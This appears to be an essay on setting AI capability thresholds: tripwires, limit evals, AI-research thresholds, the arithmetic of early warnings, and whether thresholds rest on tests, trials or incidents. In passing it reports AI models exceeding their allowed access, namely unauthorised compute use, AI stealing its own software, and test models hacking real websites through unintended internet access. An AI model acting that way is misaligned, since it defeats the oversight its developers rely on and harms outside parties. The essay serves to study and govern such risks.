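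A general measure of AI capability doesn't have to be economic. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit on pretraining loss alone could therefore miss hacking skills that a model gained in the second stage.

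### Tripwires and the hardest tests

Karnofsky starts from possible harm instead. He calls a capability a tripwire if a developer should have particular safeguards in place before a model has it, and should delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready.

A good tripwire is a capability that could plausibly lead to harm. Without safeguards, it would carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should be hard to prepare, since developers can apply easy ones as soon as a risk seems at all likely. The tripwire should be described specifically enough to guide the design of a test, and the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon. These criteria don't include how much ordinary work the model can do.

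Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that people could in principle run within a year or so. His six candidates are:

| Tripwire: AI that can... | Limit eval |
|---|---|
| Guide a non-expert to a known chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
| Help a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging weapons | People with some expertise attempt harmless work that normally takes top specialists |
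| Raise such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Hackers of that state's standard use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
| Greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Flaw researchers with early access try to find and exploit many more flaws than usual |
| Make professional persuasion far cheaper | Persuasion experts use the model to try to beat the best known cost per changed vote |
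| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | The model attempts researchers' real tasks, and developers look for faster overall progress |

Limit evals are expensive, so developers would mostly use easier tests that any model able to pass the limit eval could also pass. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through the work, so failing the easier test is reassuring. A model that passes it may still be unable to guide the novice. Even a model that passes the limit eval might be harmless in practice, but developers would have no practical test left to show this, so Karnofsky would have them assume a strong possibility of danger.

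People have since run close versions of two of these tests. Active Site's trial, an easier version of the first, found no clear benefit from 2025 models. In the other, OpenAI tested much the same skill as the limit eval for software flaws, and GPT-6 Astra broke into a real browser and operating system.

Karnofsky thinks the hacking tripwires have a weaker case for very high damage than some of the others. If he is right, the best evidence of dangerous capability comes from a field where catastrophe is less certain. He calls the list a sketch and bases it on rough damage estimates. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

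### Thresholds for automated AI research

AI research needs a different kind of threshold, because the danger comes from what faster research leads to. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) proposes two such thresholds, developed at a workshop with 20 participants from several countries.

A company reaches the first threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. For example, a company that would lose 40% of its output without the agents and 30% without half of those staff has crossed it. At that point, its staff should still understand how the company trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power for unauthorised purposes.

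The second threshold is much more extreme. AI agents reach it if they could quickly improve AI to catastrophic levels, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They would also have to use less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before AI agents reach this threshold, developers should be ready to tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks and to stop well-funded attackers, or the AI itself, from stealing their software.

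Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They think AI may never reach the second, and they propose no specific measure for it. The first is also hard to observe, because no company will lay off half its researchers as a test. They suggest tracking how much code agents write, how long a task they can complete, and how helpful staff find them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing similar figures, including the share of AI research that AI does. But outsiders may not be able to check a company's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted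 in more than one way.

A company can also act on a forecast. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. It based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models", according to the company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, was probably below the threshold.

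The two judgements are compatible, because Anthropic regards a doubling as a possible early warning of something much faster. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's main concern, a self-reinforcing process equivalent to at least a thousandfold scale-up within a year. A forecast gives a company more time to prepare than a measurement, but is even harder for outsiders to check.

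### How early the warning must come

Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Unless the safeguards are already available, a threshold at the dangerous level itself is therefore too late. If capability grows exponentially, the right level for a warning is:

dangerous level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose safeguards take 12 months to prepare and hacking capability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for its cyber time horizon in February 2026. Capability would grow 5.9-fold in those 12 months, so the warning must come at about one sixth of the dangerous level. With AISI's earlier estimate of a doubling every eight months, capability would grow 2.8-fold, so the warning could come at about one third of the dangerous level.

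If the danger began when models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 24 hours, the warning should come at about four hours with the faster doubling and eight and a half with the slower. Other preparation times give very different results:

| Time needed to prepare | Warning level with an 8-month doubling | Warning level with a 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59% of the dangerous level | 41% |
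| 12 months | 35% | 17% |
| 24 months | 12.5% | 3% |

If preparation takes two years and the faster doubling rate holds, the warning would have to come when models could do tasks of about 40 minutes, a capability few people would have found alarming.

The calculation assumes a steady rate of growth, which is not guaranteed. AISI says its exponential curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 over one winter. A government that had relied on the first figure and set its threshold at one third would have expected 12 months to prepare but had only seven. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* similarly finds that growth in the best scores on its index of general ability sped up by 90% in April 2024.

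Sudden jumps in capability can also shorten the notice a warning gives. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. A jump of that size just after a warning would cut the notice from 12 months to five. To allow for such a jump, a government could plan as if safeguards took 19 months rather than 12, which lowers the warning level from 17% to 6% of the dangerous level.

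The calculation also depends on knowing which level is dangerous. AISI acknowledges that its results don't show how well models would do against defended, real-world systems, so the 24-hour figure could easily be wrong. If danger began at 12 hours, the warning would come one doubling time too late. The calculation doesn't yet work for biology, because there is no comparable measure of how quickly AI's help to novices is growing.

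The threshold must also specify the test conditions. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. A model with a four-hour time horizon under AISI's token cap could therefore do much longer tasks for an attacker who pays for more computation.

One practical advantage of an early threshold is that researchers can measure it. AISI's tasks can show that a model has passed four hours. They are less reliable at eight and a half hours, because few of them are that long, and they are too short to show that a model has reached 24 hours.

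Companies can also gain time by slowing down. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. If this lengthened the doubling time from 4.7 months to eight, a threshold at one third of the dangerous level would give as much notice as one at one sixth does now. Preparing safeguards in advance would have a similar effect.

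### What early warnings cost

A lower threshold will cause more false alarms. If the threshold had been the median specialist's score on the virology test, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have crossed it in February 2024, more than a year before Active Site's trial found no clear benefit from stronger models. Even if those models did help novices a little, the alarm would have come very early.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. In its post about the trial, METR treats when to start developing safeguards and when they must work reliably as separate questions. An early threshold could trigger only the development work. If the danger never arrived, the company would have wasted some engineers' time, but its customers would have lost nothing. Early trials of the safeguards would also help developers reduce how many harmless scientific questions their models refuse.

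Karnofsky's principle is that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cause, including the harm from delaying useful AI. Suppose a filter costs society $1 billion and would halve the chance that AI leads to a $1 trillion pandemic. The filter is worth having if the chance without it is above 0.2%. A narrow filter can therefore be justified on weak evidence. Delaying an entire model needs much stronger evidence, because everyone who would have used it has to wait for its benefits.

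Even narrow restrictions can affect people trying to reduce the danger, as Fable 5's biology filters did. One compromise is to give vetted users access first. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 Cyber, offering it only to security professionals in a limited preview. This reduces the burden on established defenders, though a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may find it harder to get approval.

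When a test is saturated, as AISI's hacking tasks are without the token cap, a company may be unable to show whether its model has crossed a threshold. The company then has to assume that it has, or hold the model back while developing a harder test. Designing that test in advance would shorten the delay and leave the company less room to choose a convenient test afterwards.

A company can also change the threshold itself, as Anthropic did when it reworded its level for novel weapons two weeks before releasing Mythos 5. Mowshowitz expects companies to get around any threshold that a model crosses in an apparently harmless way. He wants them to honour it anyway, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a crossing doesn't count. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would have to start with lax ones. One solution would be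 to apply any looser definition only to models the company hasn't started testing.

### Tests, trials and incidents

A threshold can depend on how a model performs in tests, on what people achieve with it in a trial, or on harm that has already happened.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Can give results before release | A high score may not mean real danger | Hacking, and early warnings in biology |
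| Trials | Measure how much the model helps people | Take months and can miss moderate effects | Biological misuse by novices, persuasion |
| Incidents | Involve real attackers and defences | Some harm has already happened | Fraud and routine cybercrime |

Tests work well for measuring hacking ability because a computer can run the attack and check whether it worked. In biology, a high score on a written test is better treated as a reason to start preparing than as proof of danger.

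Trials can supply some of the missing evidence in biology. METR suggests that the implications would be clearer if a future trial found that AI raised success by, for example, 15 percentage points. But even if AI did raise success by that much, a trial the size of Active Site's would have only about a three-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so one trial that finds none shouldn't cancel a warning.

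The delay matters most for open-weight models. Their developers need the evidence before release, so they would have to rely on tests or wait for a trial.

Incidents are a good trigger when harm starts small and people can respond before it grows. Karnofsky gives the example of AI-assisted fraud, where the first cases might lead banks to invest in better detection, including detection that uses AI, before losses became enormous. The same approach could work for ordinary cybercrime, but waiting for an incident would be reckless with pandemics or simultaneous attacks on many power stations, because the first one could be catastrophic.

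Someone also has to notice the incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing, which led to three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only through a review prompted by events at OpenAI. It did respond to the year's security incidents by raising its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

None of the three triggers is enough for automated AI research. Tests cover only some of the work, a trial with researchers could be out of date before it finished, and the worst incidents might be irreversible. A threshold in this field has to rely more on company records and forecasts, so it needs outside assessors who can see the evidence and publish enough of it for others to judge their conclusions.
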